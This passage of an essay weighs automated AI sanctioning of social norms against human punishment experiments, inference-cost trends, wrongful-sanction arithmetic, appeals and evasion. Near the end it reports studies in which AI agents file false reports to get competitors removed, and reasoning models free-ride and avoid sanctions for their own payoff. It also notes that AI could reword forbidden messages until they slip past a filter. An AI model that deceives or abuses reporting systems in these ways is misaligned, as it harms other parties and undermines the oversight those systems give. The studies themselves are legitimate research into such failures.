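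It also shows why people can't always judge a norm's merit from experience. Köster and colleagues compare the poison to a real problem with maize. Some peoples traditionally prepare it with ash or another alkaline substance, which makes its niacin available and prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. Many who follow the practice can't explain why. If enforcement depended on each cook understanding the norm's purpose, the norm might disappear, and a sanctioner that reliably enforced the right recipe could save lives.

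People who leave enforcement to machines may get out of practice. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules for punishing new ones. If they do, people who grew up with automated sanctions would have fewer examples to learn from and would be less prepared for violations the machines didn't cover.

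Firing the beam takes 20 points from the agent that fires, and Köster and colleagues say this large deduction was important for keeping agents from punishing too readily. The agent receives 35 points if the target is marked and nothing if it isn't, so firing raises its score on average only if it is more than 57 percent sure. Without the deduction, firing could never lower the agent's score, and almost any suspicion would be enough reason to fire. An innocent target would still lose 35 points. Cheap sanctioning therefore needs some other penalty for mistakes, or it may replace too little punishment with too much.

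### How chance patterns become norms

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let norms emerge from the agents' own behavior instead of specifying them in the design. Each agent learns from a public record of who punished whom to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees another agent doing. It receives a small reward for punishing when it predicts disapproval and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't.

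In one game, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. The more common a color is, the faster it grows, so the group does best with a single color. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. None prefer blue. All of them would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the color they last planted and tend to turn gray when they eat, which makes free riders easy to spot.

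At first the agents punish almost at random. If they happen to punish green planters slightly more often than others, agents learn to expect this and join in, and the pattern grows. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Over 20 runs, groups that could predict disapproval were more likely to settle on a single color, and earned more, than groups that could not. Both punished about as often, so the improvement came from punishing different behavior. In a second game, agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Groups that could predict disapproval again earned more, but they also punished more.

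Some groups settled on blue, and a simplified calculation shows why this result supports both sides of the argument about automated sanctioning. Suppose each patch yields berries in proportion to its color's share of all patches, everyone eats whatever grows, and a berry is worth 2 to agents who prefer its color and 1 to everyone else.

| What the group plants | Average value per agent |
|---|---|
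| Equal shares of all three colors | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 |
| All red | 1.5 |

A group that plants only blue gets more than twice as much as a group that can't agree. This supports the view that under-enforcement is the larger problem, since an arbitrary norm was far better than none. But changing from blue to red would make half the agents better off and nobody worse off, and an agent that tries to start the change gets punished. Sanctions now protect the inferior choice, which is what people who worry about norms detached from merit object to. Which view is right about a real group depends largely on whether the group lacks a norm or already has a bad one.

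A norm's merit may still have had some influence in the game. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed a slight drift in some groups that planted mostly blue, and they suggest it may have happened because no agent preferred that color. They also acknowledge that in other games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

To keep the gains, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the agents, after an early stage of training, from updating their idea of what the group disapproved of. Without this freeze, the group's earnings in the pollution game rose sharply and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why. Agents may have gone on punishing cooperative behavior by mistake, and then learned to treat it as a violation. Or they may have forgotten how to recognize violations once these became rare. A system that learns only from sanctions could let a norm lapse because compliance leaves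 few violations to sanction. The green-door camera, which learned from compliance, had the opposite problem.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could contribute to the same public record as machines, such as by honking at a self-driving car or leaving a one-star review. Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed themselves gained less than agents with access to the whole record, so a shared record should help machines pick up local customs. It would also give people a way to steer the machines, although AI agents could flood the record with false complaints. Enough complaints about blue might tip a group toward red early in training, but complaints made after the freeze would not change what the agents counted as a violation.

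## Do people enforce bad norms less when enforcement costs them more?

The burden of enforcement protects people from bad norms only if it makes them stop enforcing those norms sooner than useful ones. Economists have run many experiments in which people pay to punish one another, and some have varied the price. Most of these experiments concern a norm that helps the group. The clearest evidence about a harmful norm comes from an experiment that did not vary the price.

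### Paying to punish people for not wasting money

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), 232 students in Melbourne played 20 rounds of a public goods game in 58 groups of four. Each round, a player received 30 units and could put up to 20 of them into a common account. In a neutral version of the game, each unit in the account returned 0.25 to every player, so the group got back what it had put in. In a harmful version, each unit returned 0.2, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. If all four players gave 20 units in the harmful version, each finished the round with 26 units instead of 30.

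In half of the groups, players could also punish each other. A penalty point cost the punisher 1 unit and took 3 from the target. The players' labels changed every round, so players couldn't work out who had punished them and take revenge.

In the neutral version, players contributed an average of 1.6 units per round without punishment and 5.6 with it. In the harmful version, they contributed 0.7 without punishment and 3.4 with it. Of the players who could punish, 72 percent did so at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given little. Players who gave less than their partners' average received 1.20 penalty points per round, compared with 0.35 for those who gave more.

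In the harmful version, players in groups with punishment earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment, or about 43 Australian cents. That equals the loss from their additional contributions alone (2.7 units × 20 rounds × 0.2), so the figure seems to leave out the cost of punishment. These groups assigned an average of 39 penalty points each in the first 19 rounds. Each point destroyed 4 units, so punishment cost another 39 units per player, far more than the 10.8 units lost through contributions. The median group assigned only 12 points, so a few very punitive groups account for much of this cost.

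The players' behavior is easier to understand from a contributor's point of view. In the harmful version, a contributor loses 0.8 on each unit and gives 0.2 to each of the other three players. If three players give 20 units and the fourth gives nothing, he ends the round with 42 and they end with 22 each. To them he looks like a free rider, although everyone would be better off if nobody contributed. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the players were applying a familiar norm of fairness or generosity to a game in which it did damage. They compare this to Christmas presents, which are also generous but inefficient. In a survey afterwards, players mostly said they had punished for fairness or to raise contributions, and hardly any mentioned revenge.

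### What people thought others expected

Abbink and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether a norm was involved. In it, 115 subjects read the instructions for the harmful game and rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Subjects could earn an extra $10 by giving the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought most people believed. More than half rated giving nothing as "very inappropriate", even though it was the only choice that wasted no money.

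Some of the subjects also read the record of a real group's first 19 rounds before rating contributions in the last one. They tended to be less critical of giving nothing, though the difference was statistically significant only for the game without punishment. Among the 30 who read about groups with punishment, those who saw more punishment condemned giving nothing more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.67). Groups that punished more may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that seeing punishment changed anyone's opinion, but we would expect the same pattern if people take a sanction as a sign that others disapprove.

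Subjects were guessing the majority's opinion, so the ratings don't show what they themselves thought. Most of them might have considered the contributions pointless while assuming that everyone else wanted them. Abbink and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out private moral commitment, which would lead some people to contribute and punish regardless of what others thought.

Whether the norm helped or harmed the group may still have had some effect. When contributing helped the group, Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave five times as much with punishment as the groups in the harmful version. But the two experiments differed in length and in how punishment worked, and givers lost more in the harmful game, 0.8 per unit instead of 0.6. Players may have cared about their own losses and not about the group's.

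Abbink and colleagues show that people will pay a moderate price to enforce a norm that makes them all poorer, but they don't show how much people would enforce it if enforcement cost more or were free.

### Two ways a higher price could matter

A higher cost might lead people to punish less in general, or to cut back more on punishing harmless behavior than on punishing harmful behavior. Only in the second case would the higher cost favor good norms over bad ones.

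On a hypothetical street, 60 percent of residents shun neighbors who dump garbage and 60 percent shun neighbors with brown doors. As in the earlier example, a norm survives only if more than 25 percent of people enforce it. If shunning becomes riskier and both figures fall to 30 percent, both norms survive. If the figures instead fall to 50 percent for dumping garbage and 10 percent for brown doors, the useful norm against dumping survives the added risk but the pointless one against brown doors does not.

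A general cutback in enforcement can sometimes have the same result. If only 40 percent had initially shunned brown doors, halving both figures would leave 30 percent enforcing the garbage norm and 20 percent enforcing the door norm, and only the door norm would collapse. But it would collapse because it had less support, and so would a useful norm with equally little support. Higher enforcement costs would then favor good norms only to the extent that those norms already had more support.

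### How much punishment people buy

There is good evidence that people in general punish less when punishing costs them more. Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, had 216 students play five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Players had entirely new partners each round, so nobody could profit from getting a free rider to contribute more later. In every round, each player faced a randomly chosen price for reducing another player's earnings by one experimental dollar.

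When punishment was free, players took an average of more than $3 from each partner. When each dollar taken cost the punisher 5 cents, they took $1.95. The average fell to $0.49 at a price of 60 cents and $0.38 at $1.20. Of the 72 players who faced the $1.20 price at some point, 14 punished someone at that price, even though they lost more than their targets did.

In *The demand for punishment*, Carpenter (2006) found a similar response among 72 students at Middlebury College. Each could see and punish only one other member of the group, which removed the temptation to leave punishment to others. The price of taking away one unit rose in steps from 0.25 to 4 in half of the sessions and fell over the same range in the other half. After allowing for how much the punisher and the target had contributed, Carpenter estimated that a 1 percent increase in price reduced punishment by 0.79 percent.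 By the last three rounds of the rising-price sessions, nobody punished.

In Carpenter's experiment, contributions declined steadily in the sessions where the price of punishment rose. In the other sessions, they dropped at first and then recovered as punishment became cheaper. However, he found no sign that being punished made an individual player contribute more in the next round.

About a third of the students in each experiment never or almost never punished. In Anderson and Putterman's questionnaire, many subjects said that punishment was irrational, because it cost them money and brought no benefit, or that it was wrong, so cost is only part of what deters people who rarely punish.

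### Expensive enforcement can also remove a useful norm

In Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, the cost of enforcement eliminated a good norm, contributing to a public good, whereas critics of automated sanctioning hope it will eliminate bad ones. The 120 participants played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, with the same payoffs from contributing as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. A penalty point always cost the punisher 1 unit but took between 1 and 4 units from the target, depending on the group, so the price of doing a given amount of damage varied between groups.

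| One unit spent on punishment takes away | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Penalty points bought in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment possible | 4.7 | 22.8 | – |
| 1 unit | 8.1 | 22.3 | 300 |
| 2 units | 11.8 | 23.9 | 256 |
| 3 units | 15.9 | 26.2 | 202 |
| 4 units | 17.0 | 28.1 | 102 |

Contributions increased over time only when each punishment point took away 3 or 4 units. They stayed roughly level at 2 units and declined at 1. Players with the weakest punishment ended up slightly poorer than players who couldn't punish at all. Players with the strongest punishment bought the fewest points, probably because so few free riders were left to punish.

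Cheap punishment does not always leave people better off, even when the norm is useful. *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (Egas and Riedl, 2008) found that cooperation lasted only when punishment cost the punisher little and hurt the target a lot. But players earned the least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. Similarly, in Anderson and Putterman's experiment, players whose punishment prices ranged from nothing to 30 cents contributed the most but earned an average of $11.36 per round, while those whose prices ranged from 30 to 70 cents earned $13.97.

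The length of the relationship probably explains the difference. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) describes how Egas and Riedl's participants changed partners in each of six rounds, so if a player reformed a free rider, another group benefited. Nikiforakis and Normann's players stayed with the same partners, punished heavily in the first five rounds, and then needed much less punishment to keep contributions high. Neighbors and coworkers are more like these fixed groups, so making a useful norm easier to enforce would probably benefit them too.

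Lasting compliance is the problem, though, when a norm is harmful. If cheaper punishment raised contributions in Abbink and colleagues' harmful game from 0.7 to 17 units, each player would waste about 65 more units over 20 rounds, six times the loss they measured. An observer would see little punishment and might think the group was doing well.

Bond also analyzed Egas and Riedl's data to see whether one player's behavior influenced people he never met. When punishment was cheap and powerful, an extra unit contributed by one player was associated with an extra 0.08 units contributed three rounds later by someone linked to him only through two other players. When punishment was weak or impossible, Bond found no effect beyond direct partners. Low contributions could spread along the same chains as high ones. The evidence is somewhat uneven, since cheap and powerful punishment didn't detectably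 change the influence of players one or two links away.

Paying people to punish can also undermine cooperation, as *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* found in an experiment with 950 participants. One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with another. A third player could then deduct $5 or $10 from the first player's money, whether or not the first had shared. In some versions, the first player learned beforehand that the third would receive a bonus for punishing. Someone who expects a penalty either way has little reason to share. If the operator of an automated system keeps the fines, people could similarly suspect that they will be fined whatever they do, even if the system is accurate.

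### Who gets punished when punishment is free

Players in these experiments sometimes punish people who have contributed generously, which researchers call antisocial punishment. If a higher price filtered out undeserved punishment, it should discourage antisocial punishment more than the punishment of free riders.

Anderson and Putterman's figures suggest that people punish top contributors less when punishment costs more, but that cost reduces other punishment by about the same proportion. The highest contributor in the group, or someone tied for highest, was the target in 23.1 percent of all cases of punishment. The figure was 22.7 percent when punishment cost something, which implies about 24 percent when it was free. Both kinds of punishment roughly doubled when punishment became free. As a share of all opportunities to punish, punishment of top contributors rose from about 6 percent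 to 14 percent, and punishment of everyone else rose from 21 percent to 42 percent.

This is only a rough test. It combines every price from 5 cents to $1.20. Ties are also common in groups of three, so a "top contributor" may have given no more than a partner. A player who punishes a generous partner may also be confused or spiteful rather than enforcing a norm. *Justine Effect* studies a narrower form of antisocial punishment, in which players punish cooperators who seem too self-sacrificing. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that charging for punishment protects people who help the group.

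Anderson and Putterman also sorted their subjects by how they punished. When they had to pay to punish, the most aggressive 22 percent took little notice of how much their targets had contributed. When punishment was free, they punished even more, but they aimed more of it at free riders. If cost filtered out badly aimed punishment, people would have chosen their targets more carefully when they had to pay.

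Carpenter's students differed in a similar way. High contributors who punished free riders cut their punishment by only 0.34 percent for each 1 percent increase in price. Free riders who punished other free riders were the most sensitive to price, cutting their punishment by 1.03 percent. Carpenter calls them hypocrites and thinks they drop their principles when acting on them becomes expensive. Free riders who punished cooperators were the least sensitive, cutting their punishment by just 0.03 percent, but there were only four of them and they punished only 12 times in total, so their results are weak evidence.

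If the difference between hypocrites and sincere cooperators holds up, a high cost of enforcement leaves it to people who follow the norm themselves. That would give some protection against norms nobody believes in, but none against harmful norms with sincere followers. The players who contributed and punished in Abbink and colleagues' harmful game seem to have been sincere.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared antisocial punishment across societies in 2008, but they too set a single price for punishing. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target, according to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*. So we can't tell from their comparison whether a higher price would have protected cooperators.

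Voting may prevent misdirected punishment better than raising the price of punishing does. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, let groups vote on whom members could punish. No group ever allowed punishment of high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, and a minority never allowed any punishment. Voting therefore let groups block the punishment of high contributors, which their members would not have stopped as individuals.

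An automated sanctioner could apply a rule chosen this way at very little expense. But the vote worked well in a game where contributions helped everyone and players had an obvious reason to protect high contributors. In the harmful game, most people thought that others disapproved of giving nothing, so a vote might have authorized punishing players who gave nothing, even though they were the only ones who wasted nothing.

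### Norms that people enforce without believing in them

Some people enforce a norm because they fear seeming disloyal. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy showed this in 2009 with experiments that included a wine tasting. Participants who had gone along with a group's judgment under social pressure then publicly criticized the one person who disagreed, which made their own agreement look genuine.

It is hard to predict how such people would respond if enforcement became more burdensome. They might be the first to stop, like Carpenter's hypocrites, because they don't care about the norm itself. But a sacrifice is more convincing evidence of loyalty than an easy remark, so a greater burden could make enforcement more useful to anyone who needs to prove himself. An automated sanctioner wouldn't depend on these people, so it would remove one occasion for insincere enforcement, though they could still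 try to look loyal by reporting their neighbors to the machine or praising the rule.

A norm can also persist because people misjudge what others will do. In Colombia, people tell one another "don't be a toad", meaning that they should mind their own business and not inform on others. Researchers tested this norm in games where a third party could punish unfair behavior and players could invoke the saying. Just giving players that option reversed the benefits of having a third-party punisher. Most players thought invoking the saying was inappropriate but expected the majority to do it. People from communities with more experience of political violence, during which informers were more likely to be ostracized, were more sensitive to the norm.

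This case counts against treating the difficulty of enforcement as a safeguard. The "toad" norm is a bad norm that makes good ones, norms of fairness, harder to enforce. Being called a toad would not deter a machine that detected unfair treatment, so the machine might restore enforcement that people want but are afraid to carry out. It could also report people to a government that wanted informers, and such governments are presumably one reason people in violent places learned to distrust informers.

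Fear of retaliation can distort enforcement even where there is no norm against enforcing. The bystanders Balafoutas and colleagues studied worried more about retaliation when a violation was serious. If people generally do, fear protects dangerous violators more than harmless eccentrics, so important norms lose more enforcement than norms against harmless behavior. An automated sanctioner would remove that disadvantage, but it would still enforce both kinds of norm.

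This argument applies mainly to direct confrontation, because people can gossip about violent and harmless neighbors alike at little risk.

### An experiment that could test the filter

None of these experiments varies both how much punishment costs the punisher and whether the norm helps the group. A new experiment could vary both, starting from Abbink and colleagues' design with groups of four.

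One thing to vary is how much a contribution helps the other players. Each unit contributed could always return 0.4 to the contributor, so complying with the norm would always cost him 0.6 per unit. The other three players could each receive 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1. The group would then get back 1.6, 1.0 or 0.7 per unit, making the norm useful, neutral or harmful. If people enforced the harmful norm less, the reason could not be that complying with it cost them more.

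The other variable is the price of punishing. A penalty point could always take 3 units from the target but cost the punisher 0, 1 or 3. Nikiforakis and Normann varied how much each point took from the target, so cheaper punishment in their experiment was also harsher. Keeping the penalty fixed would separate the effect of price from the effect of harshness.

The researchers would then compare how often players punished low contributors at each price. The following invented numbers illustrate three possible results.

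| | Useful norm: share of violations punished | Harmful norm: share of violations punished |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment is free | 60% | 40% |
| High price, general cutback | 30% | 20% |
| High price, filter for merit | 45% | 10% |
| High price, filter that works backward | 20% | 30% |

If a high price reduces all punishment proportionally, players still punish violations of the useful norm one and a half times as often as violations of the harmful one, as they did when punishment was free. Making enforcement free would then strengthen both kinds of norm, and the overall effect would depend on how many of each were close to collapse. If the price reduces enforcement of the harmful norm more, the ratio rises to four and a half, and making enforcement free would remove a safeguard. If it reduces enforcement of the useful norm more, people would be better off without the price.

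The game would also need a harmful rule that didn't resemble generosity. Players are so used to seeing contributions to a common account as good that they may punish refusal without thinking about the result. The experimenters could tell new players that everyone in earlier groups had destroyed two of their own units at the start of each round, then see whether anyone paid to punish people who kept theirs. If people enforced that rule only when it was free, but enforced contributions whatever the cost, then cost would be filtering out unfamiliar rules, some of which might be improvements.

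Automation changes more than the price of punishment, so an experiment should also have some groups delegate punishment to a computer. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, players decided whether to punish a certain kind of action and could not single out a particular person. A computer could apply such a decision as a standing rule, punishing at no cost in every later round until the group voted to cancel it. Players in other groups could also punish for free but would have to decide each case themselves. Since punishment would be free in both conditions, any difference would come from the standing rule. If the harmful norm faded when players had to keep choosing to punish but survived when the computer did it for them, then people had been limiting bad norms by reconsidering them. In that case, it would make more sense to require the group to renew the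 computer's instructions every few rounds than to keep enforcement expensive.

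## Would AI sanctioning be cheap, accurate and hard to abuse?

In a laboratory game, a computer can punish players at almost no cost because the game already records what everyone did. Outside the laboratory, the operator of an automated sanctioner has to pay for running an AI model, gathering evidence for it to judge, correcting its mistakes, hearing appeals, and keeping up with people who try to fool it. Researchers have detailed data on the price of running AI models, but they disagree about how fast it is falling.

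### The price of a judgment

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. An operator pays for every token the model reads or writes to reach a judgment, so a lower price per token doesn't save money if the model uses enough extra tokens to offset it.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by calculating the cost of running each model through an entire test in science, mathematics or programming. Among the models with the best performance for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gave a faster rate of 13 times per year.

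Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market instead of the best bargains and found a much slower decline. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its test scores, then measured how the price of a token changed at constant capability. At constant capability, the price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or between 29 and 59 percent depending on how errors in the test scores are treated. The price of any one model fell by only about 7 percent a year. Buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable than older ones and sold for similar prices.

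Suppose a judgment now costs 10 cents in model fees. If the number of tokens stays the same, the cost in two years will depend heavily on which of the four rates holds.

| Annual fall in price | Price of a judgment after two years |
|---|---|
| Factor of 13 | 0.06 cents |
| Factor of 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.4 cents |
| 40 percent | 3.6 cents |
| 7 percent | about 9 cents |

None of these rates has to continue. Zhu's main index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

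Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which matters more to an operator than the price of a token. Three versions of the index differed on whether the price rose or fell, and none showed a statistically significant change. The data on how many tokens each model used came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same figures for earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu therefore withdrew an earlier result about the price per task and concluded that the data were inadequate to test whether this price was falling as fast as Epoch AI reported.

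A housing association that wants to know whether a door is green can use the cheapest model that can tell, so the faster estimates probably fit its situation better. But easy tasks seem to get cheaper more slowly than hard ones. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a score in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest.

The association would also have to switch models to get most of the savings. A new model might classify a bluish-green door differently from the old one, so a household could become a violator just because its association switched. An operator that cares about consistency may prefer to keep paying for the old model.

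Some cases also require an investigation rather than a single check. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between problems and between runs, and that agents that used more tokens were not more successful. If investigating a violation is similar, an operator would have trouble predicting the cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the expense of giving a model more computation for each use may be temporary, because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

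### Gathering the evidence

In an earlier example, an enforcer checked 300 acts a day at a cost of 0.05 each, or 15 a day. Suppose 0.02 of that cost per check goes to the model and 0.03 to the camera, its connection and its upkeep. The daily bill would fall to 9.6 if the model became ten times cheaper, and would still be 9 if the model were free.

New York's dog rule would be hard to automate because, even if the AI model were free, the city would need cameras on every block and a way to identify each owner. It could register residents' faces or their dogs' DNA, but residents would have to pay fees or give up some privacy.

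For other norms, the evidence already exists. An online platform stores every post and a chatbot company can store every conversation, so enforcing one more rule takes only one more judgment. A rule against rudeness in messages may therefore be far cheaper to automate than a rule against dog waste, even if people care much more about clean sidewalks. Automated enforcement is likely to spread first to behavior that companies already record, whether or not it does the most harm.

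### When the system punishes the innocent

The earlier condition for when compliance pays can be extended to allow for errors. Let *e* be the probability that the system sanctions someone who complied, with *q* still standing for its coverage, *p* for the penalty and *c* for the cost of complying. A complier then expects to lose *e* × *p* on top of *c*. If nobody else punishes violators, complying pays when

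(*q* − *e*) × *p* > *c*.

With a penalty of 4, a compliance cost of 1 and coverage of 90 percent, the norm fails once *e* reaches 65 percent, because (0.90 − 0.65) × 4 = 1. People then gain too little by complying, since the system punishes most of them anyway. Making sanctions cheaper to impose would not prevent this, because the cost of imposing them isn't part of the condition.

But this also means a norm can survive many errors. A system that wrongly sanctioned half of all compliers would still give a selfish person a reason to comply, since (0.90 − 0.50) × 4 = 1.6. Inaccuracy is therefore poor protection against a bad norm, because errors would make people miserable long before they became frequent enough to make breaking the norm worthwhile.

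Even with a fairly low error rate, most sanctions can be mistakes. Suppose the system checks 1,000 acts a day, of which 10 are violations, and catches 9 of them. If it also sanctions 5 percent of the 990 compliant acts, or about 50, roughly 85 percent of its sanctions are mistakes. People are still much better off complying, since doing so reduces their expected penalty by (0.90 − 0.05) × 4 = 3.4. At a fixed error rate, the share of sanctions that are mistakes rises as compliance improves, because there are fewer real violations to find.

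An average error rate can also hide large differences. Suppose one street is so badly lit that the cameras misjudge 70 percent of its compliant residents. Complying then reduces a resident's expected penalty by only (0.90 − 0.70) × 4 = 0.8, so residents there do better to break the norm, even though people everywhere else do better to comply. The operator might conclude that the street is full of habitual offenders. Raising the penalty from 4 to 20 would make compliance worthwhile there, but each compliant resident's expected loss from wrongful sanctions would rise from 2.8 to 14.

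### Appeals

In the example with 1,000 acts, innocent people lose about 200 a day to 50 wrongful penalties of 4 each. If each check costs 0.05, the operator spends 50 on checks. If half of the wrongly sanctioned people appeal and each hearing costs 5, the operator spends another 125. Making checks ten times cheaper would reduce the operator's total only from 175 to 130.

Refusing to hear appeals would save far more, and residents would then get no refunds. The operator could get nearly the same result by making appeals slow and confusing. Many people wouldn't spend an afternoon on paperwork to contest a $50 fine, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that a system is accurate.

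Automation could prevent some disputes by avoiding the paperwork defects that led hearing officers to dismiss so many of New York's police tickets. But a properly completed ticket can still go to the wrong person, and someone who would once have had it dismissed on a technicality would have to prove the mistake.

AI could also hear appeals cheaply, but the same model looking at the same photograph again would probably repeat its mistake. An appeal is more useful if the resident can add evidence, such as a receipt showing that the brown paint was only an undercoat, or if a different judge considers the case.

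### Evasion

People who want to avoid sanctions can comply, or they can try to avoid detection. Suppose evasion costs *v* and reduces the chance of a sanction to *r*. Leaving aside wrongful sanctions, evading beats complying when

*v* + *r* × *p* < *c*.

If the penalty is 4 and evasion leaves a 10 percent chance of a sanction, someone who loses 1 by complying would spend up to 0.6 on evasion. Someone who loses 3 would spend up to 2.6. Norms that demand a lot from each person therefore attract more evasion, which offers some protection against oppressive rules. But this protection depends on how much a norm burdens the individual, not on whether the norm is good. People have plenty of reason to evade a burdensome quarantine that saves lives, and hardly any reason to evade an easy rule that slowly harms the whole group.

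AI could also make evasion easier, for instance by rewording a forbidden message until it gets past the system. The operator might then need a more capable model to catch it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running the most capable models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as the price of any given level of performance has fallen. An operator who has to keep upgrading to the most capable models to catch evaders may therefore face rising costs, even though costs would fall if the task stayed the same.

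### False reports

An operator can save on cameras by asking people to report violations. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's manager did this to find out which workers were shirking. But people may report rivals who have done nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how a system might handle such false reports.

The researchers simulated groups of AI agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had norms, such as rules against deceptive advertising or overfishing. Half of the agents were "bad". In one version, the researchers had trained the bad agents on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure computer code. In others, they told the bad agents to compete aggressively, sometimes with hints about misusing reports. Any agent could report another, and a single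 report removed the target for the rest of the 15 rounds.

The agents trained on harmful material filed false reports without being taught to. They did so most in the social media and chatbot settings, where removing any competitor was an advantage, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, agents with the same training filed mostly accurate reports, probably because anyone who overfished left less for everyone else. By contrast, agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most of the group was gone within three rounds.

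Ye and Steinhardt then had a small AI model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped, but dishonest agents could file another false report in the next round without penalty. Removing every agent whose report failed the check deterred some dishonest agents but also punished honest mistakes. In the chatbot setting with agents trained on harmful material, this penalty did worse than removing agents at random.

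The most dependable method gave each agent a reliability score:

score = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + *k* × (1 + 2 + ... + number of false reports)).

With *k* = 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A new agent starts with a score of 0.67, and three false reports reduce it to just under 0.10. The system checks a suspect once the scores of the agents reporting it add up to 0.67. One new agent can therefore trigger a check, but it would take seven agents that have each made three false reports.

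The escalation prevents agents from hiding false reports among honest ones. An agent with 10 valid and 20 false reports would have a score of 0.36 if both kinds counted equally, but escalation lowers it to about 0.02.

This method caught the same share of bad agents as removing every reported agent, with half the rate of wrongful removals. It ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. In eight of the 12, it used less computation for checking than a system that checked every report, but in one of the others it used 71 percent more. Better accuracy doesn't always require more computation, because a system that ignores known liars has fewer claims to check.

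These results come from simulations with only two kinds of agent, and none of the bad agents tried to deceive the checking model directly. Deciding who had really broken a norm was also difficult. Ye and Steinhardt used an AI judge for this, and a more expensive judge agreed with its decisions for only 81 to 89 percent of agents.

The score would work just as well for a bad norm, since a resident who correctly reported every brown door would earn an excellent one. Relying on reports preserves some of people's power to let a norm lapse, because the system does nothing if nobody complains. But one zealous household could supply all the reports needed to enforce the norm on an entire street.

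### Will language models pay to punish?

Ye and Steinhardt's agents lost nothing by reporting unless the system penalized false reports. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would give up something of their own to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each choosing in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra units, which they could keep or spend. Each unit spent could add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it.

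People in an earlier experiment with a similar design punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 units, about as much as the people did, and punished only about 6 times for every 100 rewards.

This preference would make automated sanctioning expensive. If 990 of 1,000 acts comply with a norm, rewarding compliance means paying for 990 rewards, while punishing violations means paying for 10 punishments.

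Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally less cooperative. Agents running on one of them, o1-mini, contributed 5 units or fewer 69 percent of the time and mostly avoided the group with sanctions. Some explained that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, so these results may not hold for current models, and two of the models tested played only one game each. Still, the results suggest that an AI agent left to pursue its own payoff may free ride on enforcement much as people do.

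An operator can instruct an AI to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) assigned strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model to eight agents that split restaurant bills. Each agent chose between a budget meal and a premium one, and the others paid part of the premium meal's extra cost. For moralist agents, ordering the premium meal counted as breaking the norm. The agents followed their assigned strategies reliably, and could switch to the strategy of an agent that was doing better.

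When the researchers let the model set how much punishment cost each side, the strategy that took over was to order premium meals until punished. That strategy disappeared when punishment cost the target three or six times as much as it cost the punisher. The study was preliminary and ran six simulations. Still, whether or not people really punish those who fail to punish, a language model will apparently do so if the operator describes the strategy in a few sentences.

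The choice of model may matter as much as the instructions. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents shared a lake, voted on a fishing rule, and punished one another at a loss to themselves. When the fish population grew fast, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents typically failed after about 30. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its fishing rule as it learned about the lake, but GPT-4o left its rule almost unchanged. Some smaller models that began with instructions to conserve fish caught too few and starved even though the lake was well stocked.

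Gupta and colleagues also showed that cooperation collapses faster after punishment stops, but only in a simpler simulation whose agents followed programmed formulas. It remains unclear how far punishment helped keep the language-model groups together.

### Harsher than the neighbors

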